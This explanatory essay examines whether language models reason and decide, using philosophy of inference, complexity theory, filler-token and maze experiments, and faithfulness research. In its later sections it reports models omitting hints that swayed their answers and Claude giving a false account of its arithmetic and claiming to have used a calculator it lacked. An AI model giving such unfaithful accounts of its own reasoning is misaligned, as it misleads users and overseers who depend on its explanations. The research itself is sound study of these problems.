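Chatbots appear to pursue goals in a modest sense. A coding agent that runs a test, reads the error message and tries another repair is adjusting its behaviour to reach a result. Salvaggio would attribute the purpose to people, since the text "mediates the intent of the company that has built it". But much of what employees write also mediates their company's intent, and employees still make decisions.

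The last claim doesn't depend on imitation or probability, since it would apply equally to a machine that had never seen any text and never made a random choice. Some people hold it for serious reasons, but experiments on language models can't help settle it.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" is used for claims about both word counts and accountability, which lets people on both sides change the subject. If critics lose the argument about word counts, they can switch to accountability, while enthusiasts can act as if that question had been settled too.

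### One name for many systems

The phrase "stochastic parrot" also obscures differences between the systems it covers, which include a model that DeepSeek trained with rewards for correct answers, a product that searches the web and runs programs, and GPT-2, which couldn't give useful advice about a bear attack. In a 2026 post titled "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot", Mitchell, one of the four co-authors, distinguishes language models from the larger AI systems that people build with them.

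*On Flocks*, another of Salvaggio's 2026 essays from Cybernetic Forests, explains why Mitchell's post gave Salvaggio pause. Salvaggio had coined "stochastic flocks" for products in which several copies of a model direct and check each other, but was no longer sure that the metaphor suited them. Salvaggio had also found that many people stop listening when they hear the word "parrots". Bender replied publicly that the hostility to this particular metaphor was "not unrelated to misogyny", and Salvaggio agreed.

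Salvaggio also reads the original phrase more narrowly than most people do, as a description of what we can reliably infer from a model's output rather than a judgment of what the model could do. On this reading, the phrase is a claim about evidence, like the sixth line of the argument above, and most of the replies don't address it. The reading is generous, though, because the original paper also states that "no actual language understanding is taking place".

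### What the critics argue now

Bender has sometimes gone further than the papers did. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports Bender saying in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and comparing using one to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. If this means that models are right no more often than chance, it's false: GPT-6 Astra answered the question about Belgrade's airport correctly all 20 times. Bender may have meant that the process doesn't select for truth, and produces true and false sentences in the same way. That describes pretraining fairly well, but not training that rewards a model only when a program has confirmed its answer.

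Timnit Gebru's criticism is now mostly about money and power. Interviewed in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she says that "magical machine gods don't exist" and that talk of AI saving or destroying humanity serves billionaires who want to control it themselves. Salvaggio argues that serious criticism never depended on the models being useless. Someone who finds a coding agent useful may still want to know about the hidden labour behind it, its energy use and who is responsible when the code fails. These concerns would remain even if everyone agreed that the agent reasons.

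In September 2025, Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot named Diella would become a cabinet minister and decide on public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender argues that if these decisions follow fixed rules, a machine can apply them, but that they far more likely require judgment, in which case the officials are avoiding a duty that voters elected them to perform. Bender expects the chatbot's choices to be random at best and to repeat old biases at worst. But Bender's main point, about duty, doesn't depend on that prediction. Even if Diella compared the bids more thoroughly than any minister had, somebody would still have to answer to the losing companies and the public for the result.

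## What reasoning and deciding would require

Whether Diella would really decide anything, and whether Claude 3.5 Haiku reasoned its way from Dallas to Austin, depends partly on what "decide" and "reason" mean. Millière (2026) traces such disputes to deep disagreements about language and cognition. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, argues that the disputes are not just about words, because people who say that AI can't "really think" often conclude that it can't plan or discover anything new. Different theories of reasoning require different evidence, so a critic and a defender could disagree about whether the same traced computation is reasoning and both be right by their own standards.

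### Taking one thing to support another

Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012) starts with someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, and concludes that they are wet. What makes the last of these three thoughts an inference, rather than just the one that follows the other two?

Reasoning requires more than earlier thoughts causing a later one. A depressed person's thought "I am having so much fun" may immediately cause the thought that there is so much suffering in the world, but the person hasn't inferred the second thought from the first. Boghossian therefore proposes the Taking Condition, under which the thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. The condition explains why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, although it follows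 from them. Without a proof, an ordinary person can't see the axioms as supporting it.

Perhaps taking the premises to support the conclusion just means believing that they do. Lewis Carroll's 1895 story about Achilles and the Tortoise shows why this is risky. The Tortoise accepts the premises $p$ and "if $p$, then $q$" but asks why it must also accept $q$. Achilles adds the missing link as a new premise, and the Tortoise accepts that too and repeats its question. The list of premises grows forever:

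$$p, \quad p \to q, \quad (p \wedge (p \to q)) \to q, \quad \dots$$

The belief must therefore stay in the background rather than become another premise. But the difference between a premise and a background belief is that the conclusion rests on the premise, and "resting on" is what the theory was supposed to explain. Boghossian also tries to explain inference using rules instead of beliefs. But someone who follows the rule "answer every email at once" has to notice that an email has arrived and infer that it needs an answer now, so following a rule seems to already require inference.

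Boghossian argues that a reason must have had an effect at the time. This rules out the proposal that a person's reasons are whatever the person would cite if asked, a standard chatbots could easily meet. He accepts that such an answer can be very good evidence of the person's reasons, but the person may still have acted on something else. Likewise, a chatbot that cites the damp may have based its recommendation on something else.

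Boghossian is writing about reasoning that is conscious and voluntary. An experiment showing that the damp affected the recommendation would not show that a model reasons in this sense, and neither would passing every test of logic.

The Taking Condition may be too demanding for people as well. A child playing hide-and-seek sees a friend's bicycle against a tree and works out that the friend must be behind the hedge, probably without any concept of a premise. Wright (2012), replying to Boghossian, recommends dropping the condition.

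### Steps that depend on one another

*Inference Without the Taking Condition* also argues that people can infer a conclusion without representing that the premises support it. On this kind of view, the premises must lead to the conclusion in the right way, and the example of the depressed person shows that "the right way" needs to be explained.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, explain inference in terms of rules built into the thinker. The thoughts must have parts arranged somewhat like the words of a sentence, and the rule must apply because of that arrangement, regardless of what the thoughts are about. The thinker needn't be conscious of the rule, and the rule can be a bad one, such as one that leads from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "the streets are wet" to "it rained".

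Mistakes don't prove that a system isn't reasoning. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) make this point in *How LLMs Might Think* against the philosophers Stoljar and Zhang, who argued that ChatGPT would have to be rational if it thought at all. A teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's homework doesn't conclude that the student made no inference.

The way Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin fits the general idea of dependent steps, since its answer changed to Sacramento when researchers replaced Texas with California inside the network. This doesn't prove that the network follows a formal rule, because separate associations of Texas with Austin and California with Sacramento would give the same result. Induction heads come closer to following a formal rule, since they continue a repeated pattern even when it consists of invented names. But continuing a pattern is very different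 from drawing a conclusion, and Gottlieb and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models have only a limited ability to combine parts systematically.

They also describe the philosopher Cameron Buckner's theory of inference, which doesn't require formal rules. Lions rarely hunt giraffes, but one group has learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick them. Buckner counts their judgment that such a giraffe is safe to attack as an inference from similar cases. By that standard, a network that responds differently to the same word in different contexts is at least a candidate for making inferences.

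### Can reasons change its mind?

Gottlieb and colleagues propose a behavioural test to distinguish inference from association. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may still feel sick at the smell of it after learning that the fish had been poisoned. Extinction (meeting the smell repeatedly without getting sick) or counterconditioning (linking it with something pleasant) breaks the association, but the information doesn't. A step from one thought to another is probably an association if only these methods can change it, whereas a step that reasons can change suggests inference.

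They then go through the ways to change a language model's behaviour:

- **More pretraining** resembles extinction. A model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" will stop doing so after enough ordinary text.
- **Human feedback** resembles counterconditioning, because low scores discourage a response.
- **Changing the temperature** doesn't target any particular step, so it tells us nothing about that step.
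- **Chatting** is the difficult case. If the user says that the landlord will fix the damp and the chatbot then recommends Mill Street, a reason seems to have changed its conclusion.

Gottlieb and colleagues deny that language models act for reasons. They argue that acting for a reason requires believing it, and that a model's beliefs would have to be in its weights, which a chat doesn't change. They conclude that if language models think at all, they probably only associate.

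The claim about weights is the weak point. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) distinguish standing representations, stored in the weights, from active ones in the activations, which can change during a conversation. On this view, a model could come to believe, without any change to its weights, that the landlord will fix the damp. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that in-context learning doesn't look much like association. The test therefore seems to favour inference unless one accepts their assumption about where beliefs are stored.

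Other philosophers set the bar much lower. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that reasoning in these models is not meaningfully separate from inference under uncertainty. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that even a model that only repeated its training text would face an extraordinarily difficult inference problem in choosing which text to repeat. Gottlieb and colleagues counter such arguments by noting that the human visual system makes inferences from ambiguous signals, but we don't say that a person infers something just by seeing it. Similarly, part of a network might perform inferences that the model as a whole doesn't. But while the line between a person and a part of their brain is fairly clear, nobody has drawn a comparable line for language models.

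### Answering for what one says

The philosopher Robert Brandom treats reasoning as something people do with one another. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad explains that on this view, someone who gives a reason takes on commitments. If those commitments conflict, the speaker can lose the right to them and then has to repair or withdraw what they said. Muhammad applies this standard to Claude's short answer to the question of whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and asks whether the model is taking part in this practice or producing only "reason-shaped prose".

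An adviser who rejects the Mill Street flat because damp gets worse should also count damp against a third flat. If the adviser recommends a damp flat an hour later without comment, the user can object, and the adviser should explain the inconsistency. A researcher could set up this situation with a chatbot and count how often it points out the conflict and resolves it sensibly.

The result would show how well the chatbot keeps track of commitments. To have commitments, it would also need other people to hold it to them. At present, hardly anyone would accuse the same model of going back on its word if it praised a damp flat in a conversation with someone else.

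### Is an imitation of reasoning enough?

Floridi and colleagues deny that language models infer causes, while Hendrik Kempt and Alon Lavie, in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, argue that models reason by imitating people. Neither paper reports a new experiment, so they disagree about how to interpret other researchers' findings.

Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as solving problems or producing new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they think this can be purely a matter of behaviour. Children partly learn to reason by copying others, and adults use many methods they don't fully understand. Floridi and colleagues think the process matters, because inferring the best explanation means comparing explanations, and a system can produce the usual wording of a comparison without making one. The behavioural definition is easier to test, but it excludes a pocket calculator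 only if we already know which capacities are intellectual.

Kempt and Lavie also disagree with Floridi and colleagues about whether models check their answers. Floridi and colleagues argue that models propose hypotheses without testing them, and offer an explanation even when a careful person would ask for more information. In their example, Alice finds Bob unconscious beside a spilt cup of coffee, and a model suggests that he slipped or fainted and says that slipping seems plausible. Kempt and Lavie answer that reasoning models try out solutions, find errors in their own text and correct them.

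Floridi and colleagues anticipate this reply and point out that such hidden working also consists of predicted tokens. But a model can still carry out a check by predicting tokens. If it subtracts €980 from €1,150 and then adds the €170 back to €980, it has checked its arithmetic. Neither the model nor a person who had read only that one sentence could find out what happened to Bob.

Floridi and colleagues compare a model that beats people on a test to a student who has seen many worked examples and may be lost when a problem has a new twist. Kempt and Lavie concede that the models are brittle and lack common sense, but reply that most people also fall short of Newton and often rely on habit and experience. The study of logical fallacies that the critics cite tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it's a poor guide to current models.

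Floridi and colleagues are closer to Kempt and Lavie on cause and effect. According to Floridi and colleagues, a person who sees smoke infers a real fire, while a model has learned that the word "fire" goes with the word "smoke". But they grant that models answer many questions about causes correctly. Kempt and Lavie grant that models lack grounding in the world, but deny that all reasoning needs it.

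Kempt and Lavie consider producing the written steps to be a form of reasoning in itself, though they don't claim that the steps report the underlying computation, and see only limited reason to believe that current models can report it. But they also cite a finding that doesn't fit this view well. On some tasks, models get the same result when meaningless filler tokens replace the written steps, so they didn't solve those problems by imitating a person thinking aloud.

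### Settling a question

A person can reason about two flats for weeks without deciding. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that deciding means forming an intention, which settles the question and guides later conduct. Someone who has decided on the Park Road flat stops viewing others, turns down plans that conflict with the move and starts thinking about hiring a van. New information can reopen the question, but the person doesn't keep reconsidering it. Intentions also lead to further intentions. In an example from Boghossian (2018), someone intends to go to Paris, believes that going requires buying a ticket, and so forms the intention to buy one.

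By this standard, a chatbot that recommends Park Road hasn't decided where anyone will live. It may have decided what to recommend, but the reply ends soon afterwards, so that decision has little further conduct to guide. When Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared the word "rabbit" at the end of a line, it settled something early that shaped what followed, though on a very small scale.

Agents that carry out long tasks are a better test. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares a language model to the main character of *Memento*, who can't form new memories and pursues his goals using notes and photographs. A coding agent can likewise write a plan into its context and return to it. A researcher could interrupt the agent with an irrelevant suggestion, then give it a good reason to change the plan. If the agent has an intention in Bratman's sense, it should normally ignore the suggestion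 and respond to the reason. The researcher could also delete the plan. If the agent then lost track of the task, the written plan had been guiding it, and part of the intention was stored in a text file.

Barandiaran and Almendros use a much stricter standard for agency. An agent must produce or sustain itself as an individual, have norms that come from its own need to survive, and be the source of its interactions with the world. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. ChatGPT doesn't, because people keep it running and set its goals, and its survival doesn't depend on its own actions. They call its behaviour "purpose-structured" because it learned from text that people wrote for purposes of their own.

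Few people dispute those facts about ChatGPT, but it's less clear that they bear on deciding. A bacterium meets the conditions but doesn't settle questions or make plans, so meeting them isn't enough for deciding in Bratman's sense. The conditions may not be necessary either. If engineers built a machine that made long-term plans, kept to them and revised them for good reasons, it would be odd to say that it decided nothing just because someone else maintained it.

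### Preferences that stay the same

Economists usually describe choices in terms of preferences. If someone prefers Park Road to Mill Street, and Mill Street to a third flat, they should also prefer Park Road to the third flat. When all of a person's choices fit together in this way, economists can summarize them by giving each option a number, called its utility.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such numbers in language models by asking them to choose between many pairs of outcomes. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so they treated the utility of each outcome as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then:

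$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If Park Road's mean is 1 higher than Mill Street's and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose Park Road about 84% of the time. Such utilities described the choices of larger models well, and more capable models contradicted themselves less often, a pattern that random answers wouldn't produce.

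But *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the preferences models state are highly unstable when the format of the question changes. Both results can be true, because a model could rank outcomes consistently under each wording but differently from one wording to another. Averaging can also hide this instability. A model that always picks whichever flat the question names first will look indifferent between the two if a researcher averages over both orders.

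Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user, might explain the different answers, with the model sometimes saying things it doesn't believe. Either could be true, but a defender could use them to explain away almost any inconsistency, so they are useful only if they predict which answers will change.

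The same difficulty affects an experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein cite. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had already played the responder. GPT-4 offered the same amount either way, but tended to ask for less as the responder if it had already played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests an ability to use game theory, but it could also mean that the models' preferences shift with whatever is in the context.

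People's choices also depend on wording, such as whether a doctor gives survival rates or death rates. Some inconsistency in a model's choices therefore doesn't show that it isn't deciding, unless people don't decide either. Perfect consistency would be weak evidence of deciding, since a program that sorts flats by price is also perfectly consistent.

### Useful predictions and played characters

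The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing beliefs and aims to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour well. For example, even someone who has a chess program's code can most easily predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules.

If we assume that the chatbot wants to help the user and believes that Mill Street is damp, we can predict that news of the repair will make it more favourable to Mill Street. The description "it outputs likely text" doesn't let us predict this unless we can work out the probabilities. But if the recommendation depended mainly on which flat the user mentioned first, the assumption would lead to poor predictions, and we would no longer be justified in making it.

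This makes deciding easy to test but gives the word a weaker meaning than many people expect. Shanahan warns that words such as "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see language models as more human-like than they are. Masley replies to this kind of worry that nobody objects to saying a forklift "lifts" things. Masley adds that avoiding a word also misleads people if it suggests a system lacks an ability it has.

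*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers a compromise by attributing the beliefs and aims to a character that the model plays. Its example is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says that it has thought of an object, answers the user's questions and then reveals the object. If the user regenerates the last answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. The model had apparently not selected an object at the start, although the character claimed to have chosen one.

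On this view, the helpful assistant chose Park Road in roughly the sense that Hamlet chose to stage a play. This leaves open whether the network compared the flats. The view could also explain some of the instability, because a new wording may bring out a different character. But even if a character made the choice, a chatbot with access to a bank account would transfer real money for the deposit, and the view doesn't settle who is responsible for the consequences.

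### What experiments could show

The table lists the observation that each account needs.

| Account | Observation it needs | Could an experiment supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Taking premises to support a conclusion** | A conscious grasp of the support, which leads to the conclusion | Only partly. Researchers could find a state that tracks support and affects the answer, but there is no agreed test for consciousness in a language model |
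| **Dependent steps** | Changing an intermediate result changes the conclusion accordingly | Yes. Researchers have done this for Dallas and Austin, but not for advice about flats |
| **Built-in formal rules** | The same operation works on any content because of its structure | Yes in principle, with invented content and changes to the activations |
| **Responding to reasons** | Relevant information changes the conclusion and irrelevant information doesn't | Yes for the behaviour. Whether the model believes the information depends on a theory of belief |
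| **Social practice** | The speaker keeps track of commitments, and others hold the speaker to them | Only for keeping track. The rest depends on people and institutions |
| **Reasoning as behaviour** | The system solves new problems and corrects its own errors | Yes |
| **Intention** | A plan guides later steps, survives distractions and gives way to good reasons | Yes, with agents that work on long tasks |
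| **Self-maintaining agency** | The system sustains itself and gets its norms from its own survival | No experiment is needed, since current chatbots clearly don't do this |
| **Stable preferences** | Choices stay consistent across wordings, orders and conversations | Yes |
| **Dennett's view** | Beliefs and aims predict new behaviour better than other descriptions do | Yes |
| **Played characters** | Choices follow the role that the context sets up | Yes for the pattern, but it can't show whether the choice belongs to the character or the model |

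## Whether written reasoning explains the answer

Writing the sentence about damp in the reply on the two flats might help the network reach a better verdict, and reading it might help the user see what the verdict depended on. A step can do one without the other. Some models answer better after a row of dots, which gives a reader no information. An explanation that a model writes after its answer may be accurate, but it can't have helped to produce that answer.

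### Why extra tokens add computing power

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, say 60. Each layer works from the results of the layer below it, at its own position and earlier ones. So there are at most 60 rounds of calculation between the question and the next token, however long the question is. The cached keys and values can't add to these rounds, because they only pass results from lower layers to higher ones.

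Each written token goes back to the first layer, which reads it as part of the new context. With $T$ written tokens, a chain of dependent calculations in a 60-layer model can run through about $60(T+1)$ layers. Each token carries at most $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, since it is one choice among 50,000, but the model can write thousands of tokens.

Suppose five tenants keep swapping rooms, two at a time, and the user asks who has which room after 1,000 swaps. A model can write down the new arrangement after every swap, as a person would, so that each line needs only one small change to the line before. To answer immediately, the network would have to combine all 1,000 swaps in its 60 layers. It might be able to do this in ten rounds, by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining those pairs, and so on. But a longer list of swaps would take more rounds, and the network has a fixed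 number of layers.

Theorists make this precise with circuits. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, using a reasonable number of gates that compute AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote. Earlier proofs showed that if the number of bits in each stored number grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in this class. Most theorists believe the room-swapping problem is outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) proved a similar limit for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. For any fixed depth, there is a problem size at which no such transformer of reasonable width can always give the right answer immediately. This result also assumes a standard conjecture about circuits.

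Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power a given number of written steps adds:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

Here $n$ is the length of the input and $t(n)$ is the number of steps. The left term is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ operations. The middle term is the set that some transformer can solve with $t(n)$ steps, and the right term is the set that a Turing machine can solve with about $t(n) + \log n$ cells of memory. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can track the tenants' rooms. If it can grow as any polynomial of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial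 time, though proving this also requires an upper bound on time. If it grows only logarithmically, transformers gain little or nothing.

The left half of the formula depends on idealizing the transformer so that attention heads average equally over the positions they select, a position can't attend to itself, and the network uses a slightly generalized form of normalization. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such results, also lists a proof that transformers with softmax attention, the kind real models use, can simulate any Turing machine if given unlimited steps.

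Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assumed that each number has a fixed number of bits, as on real hardware. Without written steps, such a transformer can't even solve every problem in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. With $T$ steps, it can compute anything a circuit of $T$ gates can, though its vectors have to grow with the logarithm of the input length, and each input length may need its own weights. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks that include combining permutations, which is the general form of the tenants' problem. Shallow networks learned these tasks with written steps, but networks without them needed many more layers or failed.

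The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. They also apply only to steps that record the right intermediate results, so they don't establish whether a particular chatbot's steps do.

### Dots, and searches of the wrong maze

A dot carries no information about the problem, but it gives the network an extra position to compute at. This allows more calculations in parallel but not a longer chain of them, because the dot that returns to the first layer is the same whatever the network has computed.

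In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether writing dots before the answer helps a model solve a problem called 3SUM. The model is given a list such as 05, 75, 22 and 13, and has to say whether any three entries add up to 00 when it adds each column separately and keeps only the last digit. Here 75, 22 and 13 do. A small transformer with 34 million weights got every problem right with dots. Without them its accuracy stayed low, even after five times as much training. But the model learned to use the dots only when its training included worked solutions whose steps could all be done at the same time. Commercial models of the period, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, did no better with dots on ordinary tests.

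Some later models benefit from filler text without any special training. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of 907 fairly easy competition problems right when it had to answer immediately. Putting either the numbers from 1 to 300 or 300 words of dummy Latin before the answer raised its score to 51%. With up to 12,000 tokens of real reasoning, it solved 90.6%, so the gain from filler was about an eighth of the gain from written reasoning. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gained nothing measurable from filler, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53% to 32% on generated arithmetic problems.

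Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, have good evidence that filler does more than make the prompt look like one where a correct answer follows, at least in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. For example, they asked DeepSeek V3 to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. They could read the two numbers out of its activations at the filler dots, the first early and the second later, followed by the sum just before the answer. When the model got such a question wrong, they could usually still read out the two numbers but not the sum.

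The researchers then copied the cached keys and values at the dots from one question to another. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", this made the model give the other question's answer in 13% of cases, and generally moved that answer far up the model's ranking. Since most answers didn't switch, the dots held only part of the calculation. But changing only the dots couldn't have promoted that particular answer if they had only a general effect on how the model answers.

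Brauer and colleagues also compared dots with written steps on systems of equations. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. When the model wrote out the steps, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. This is some evidence that written steps do something that dots don't.

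Experiments with mazes provide the strongest evidence against trusting written steps. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. Some models first had to write out the search that A*, a standard algorithm, would carry out, listing each square it considers and the costs. Because A* has exact rules, a program could check every line. For other models, the researchers shuffled the searches in the training data, so that each maze came with a correct path but the search for an unrelated maze.

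| What the training examples contained | Correct paths | Correct paths with a valid search |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | none written |
| Path and its own search | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Path and another maze's search | 83.3% | 0% |

The models trained on the wrong searches did slightly better than those trained on the right ones. In a second experiment, with a different kind of training maze, the models trained on wrong searches did much better on unfamiliar cave-like grids (95.4% versus 62.1%). Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths didn't correct the searches either. In one case, it raised the share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths that had a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

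The models trained on shuffled searches can't have explored the maze, found the goal and reported the path in the way their written searches might well suggest to a reader. The text may have worked as filler, giving the network more positions in which to find the path, though nobody has shown this. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that consistency matters more than meaning, since small amounts of shuffling lowered accuracy and complete shuffling didn't.

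*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) draws on the maze experiments to argue that we shouldn't call such text reasoning or thinking. The experiments don't support so broad a conclusion, because they show only that meaningful steps are unnecessary for one task of limited size, in models that learned nothing else. The checker also rejected a search thousands of tokens long if it contained a single illegal line, so a model could follow most of the algorithm and still fail. In the example of the tenants' rooms, theory predicts that dots won't be enough once the list of swaps is long, but that steps recording the arrangement will be.

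### What models leave out

Even if the steps help, they may omit something that influenced the answer. The usual test is to add an influence to the prompt and see whether the model mentions it. Suppose we ask about the flats twice, and the second time we add that a friend who is an estate agent prefers Mill Street. If the model switches its recommendation to Mill Street but gives only the short walk to work as its reason, it has left out the friend's preference, which changed the answer.

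In one experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt and arranged the options so that the right answer was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions, including ones where it was wrong. Their explanations gave other reasons for the new answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, reworded them or inserted mistakes, and had Claude models answer from the altered text. If a model gives the same answer without most of the steps, it didn't need them. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the model was using what it had written. How much the answers depended on the written steps varied a great deal from task to task.

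Turpin's and Lanham's tests detect different faults, and a chain of thought can pass one and fail the other. The estate agent's opinion might lead the model to write only about the walk to work, and those sentences might then produce the verdict. The chain of thought would pass Lanham's test because the verdict depends on the written steps, but fail Turpin's because those steps leave out the agent's opinion, which shaped them.

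Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write much longer chains, by planting six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. They counted how often the chain mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length isn't a sign that an explanation is complete.

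Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models, including several from early 2026, in 41,832 runs. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. One said that a Stanford professor believed it, another that the model had given it in an earlier conversation, and another that it came from unauthorized access to the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested, which happened 10,276 times. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint was

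$$\frac{\text{influential hints that the chain acknowledges}}{\text{all influential hints}} = \frac{7{,}161}{10{,}276} \approx 69.7\%$$

The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and Young found it only weakly related to model size. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

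These rates are much higher than Chen's, but they depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen's. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the two studies used different standards for acknowledgment. The choice of standard can make a large difference. For the professor hint, the main judge (another language model) gave a rate of 53.9%, while a second method that first searched for key phrases gave 97.3%. The judge had to decide whether the chain relied on the hint, and a chain can mention the professor without relying on the hint. It seems safe to conclude that reasoning models often leave out what swayed them, but not to quote any one percentage as the rate.

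Many users see only the final answer, which often leaves out the hint. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information. Some of the gap may instead arise because the prompt asked for one option, and a reply that only names an option wouldn't mention the hint.

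Planting hints also tests only the influences that researchers think of. Two later studies tried to measure faithfulness without hints. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used questions on which a small open model gave the same answer with and without written steps. They identified the internal features that were active as it answered in both cases. Removing these shared features made the answer much less probable, while removing the same number of other features had almost no effect. So the two ways of answering share important internal causes, which the written steps did not always mention. But since the model was about to give the same answer in both cases, some of the shared features may have just represented that answer.

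Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, asked whether each step depends on the earlier steps that are supposed to support it. They split the influence of earlier steps into $D_2$, from steps that logically support the later one, and $D_1$, from everything else the model has written. The unfaithful share is $D_1/(D_1+D_2)$. If the verdict on the flats follows from the rent and the damp, but a passing remark about the bus also shifts it, the remark adds to $D_1$. When this share was high, models were less certain of their answers but not consistently more likely to be wrong. Checking that an answer is right therefore doesn't tell us whether the steps explain it. The measure misses hints planted in the question because it covers only what the model wrote.

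### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare an explanation directly with the calculation it describes. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum at about 92 and separately using a memorized fact about 6 and 9 to work out that the answer ends in 5.

The researchers then gave the model the same sum in a chat and asked for a one-word answer, which was 95. When they asked for a brief explanation, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the answer in this chat and found the same features as before, so the model hadn't switched to the school method.

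The explanation is partly right, since the network did use a memorized fact about 6 and 9. But the tracing found no carried 1 and no separate sum for the tens, only the rough estimate. The tracing tool misses part of what the network does, so it could in principle have missed a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three other models also add by a method that isn't taught at school. These models represent numbers along a helix and combine their positions on it.

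Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, which describe carrying the 1, but had to learn to do sums internally without such examples. Ordinary training doesn't compare the explanation with the method the network uses, so the two need not match.

The order also matters, because an explanation that is false when written after the answer can be useful working when written before it. Here the explanation came after. If the model had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", those tokens would have been in its context when it worked out the tens, and it might have used them.

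Lindsey and colleagues also examined steps that came before the answer. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was 0.8, and the tracing showed that it had found the square root of 64 on the way, so the written steps were accurate. When the problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't easily calculate, it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none. The researchers saw no sign of a calculation and think the model was guessing.

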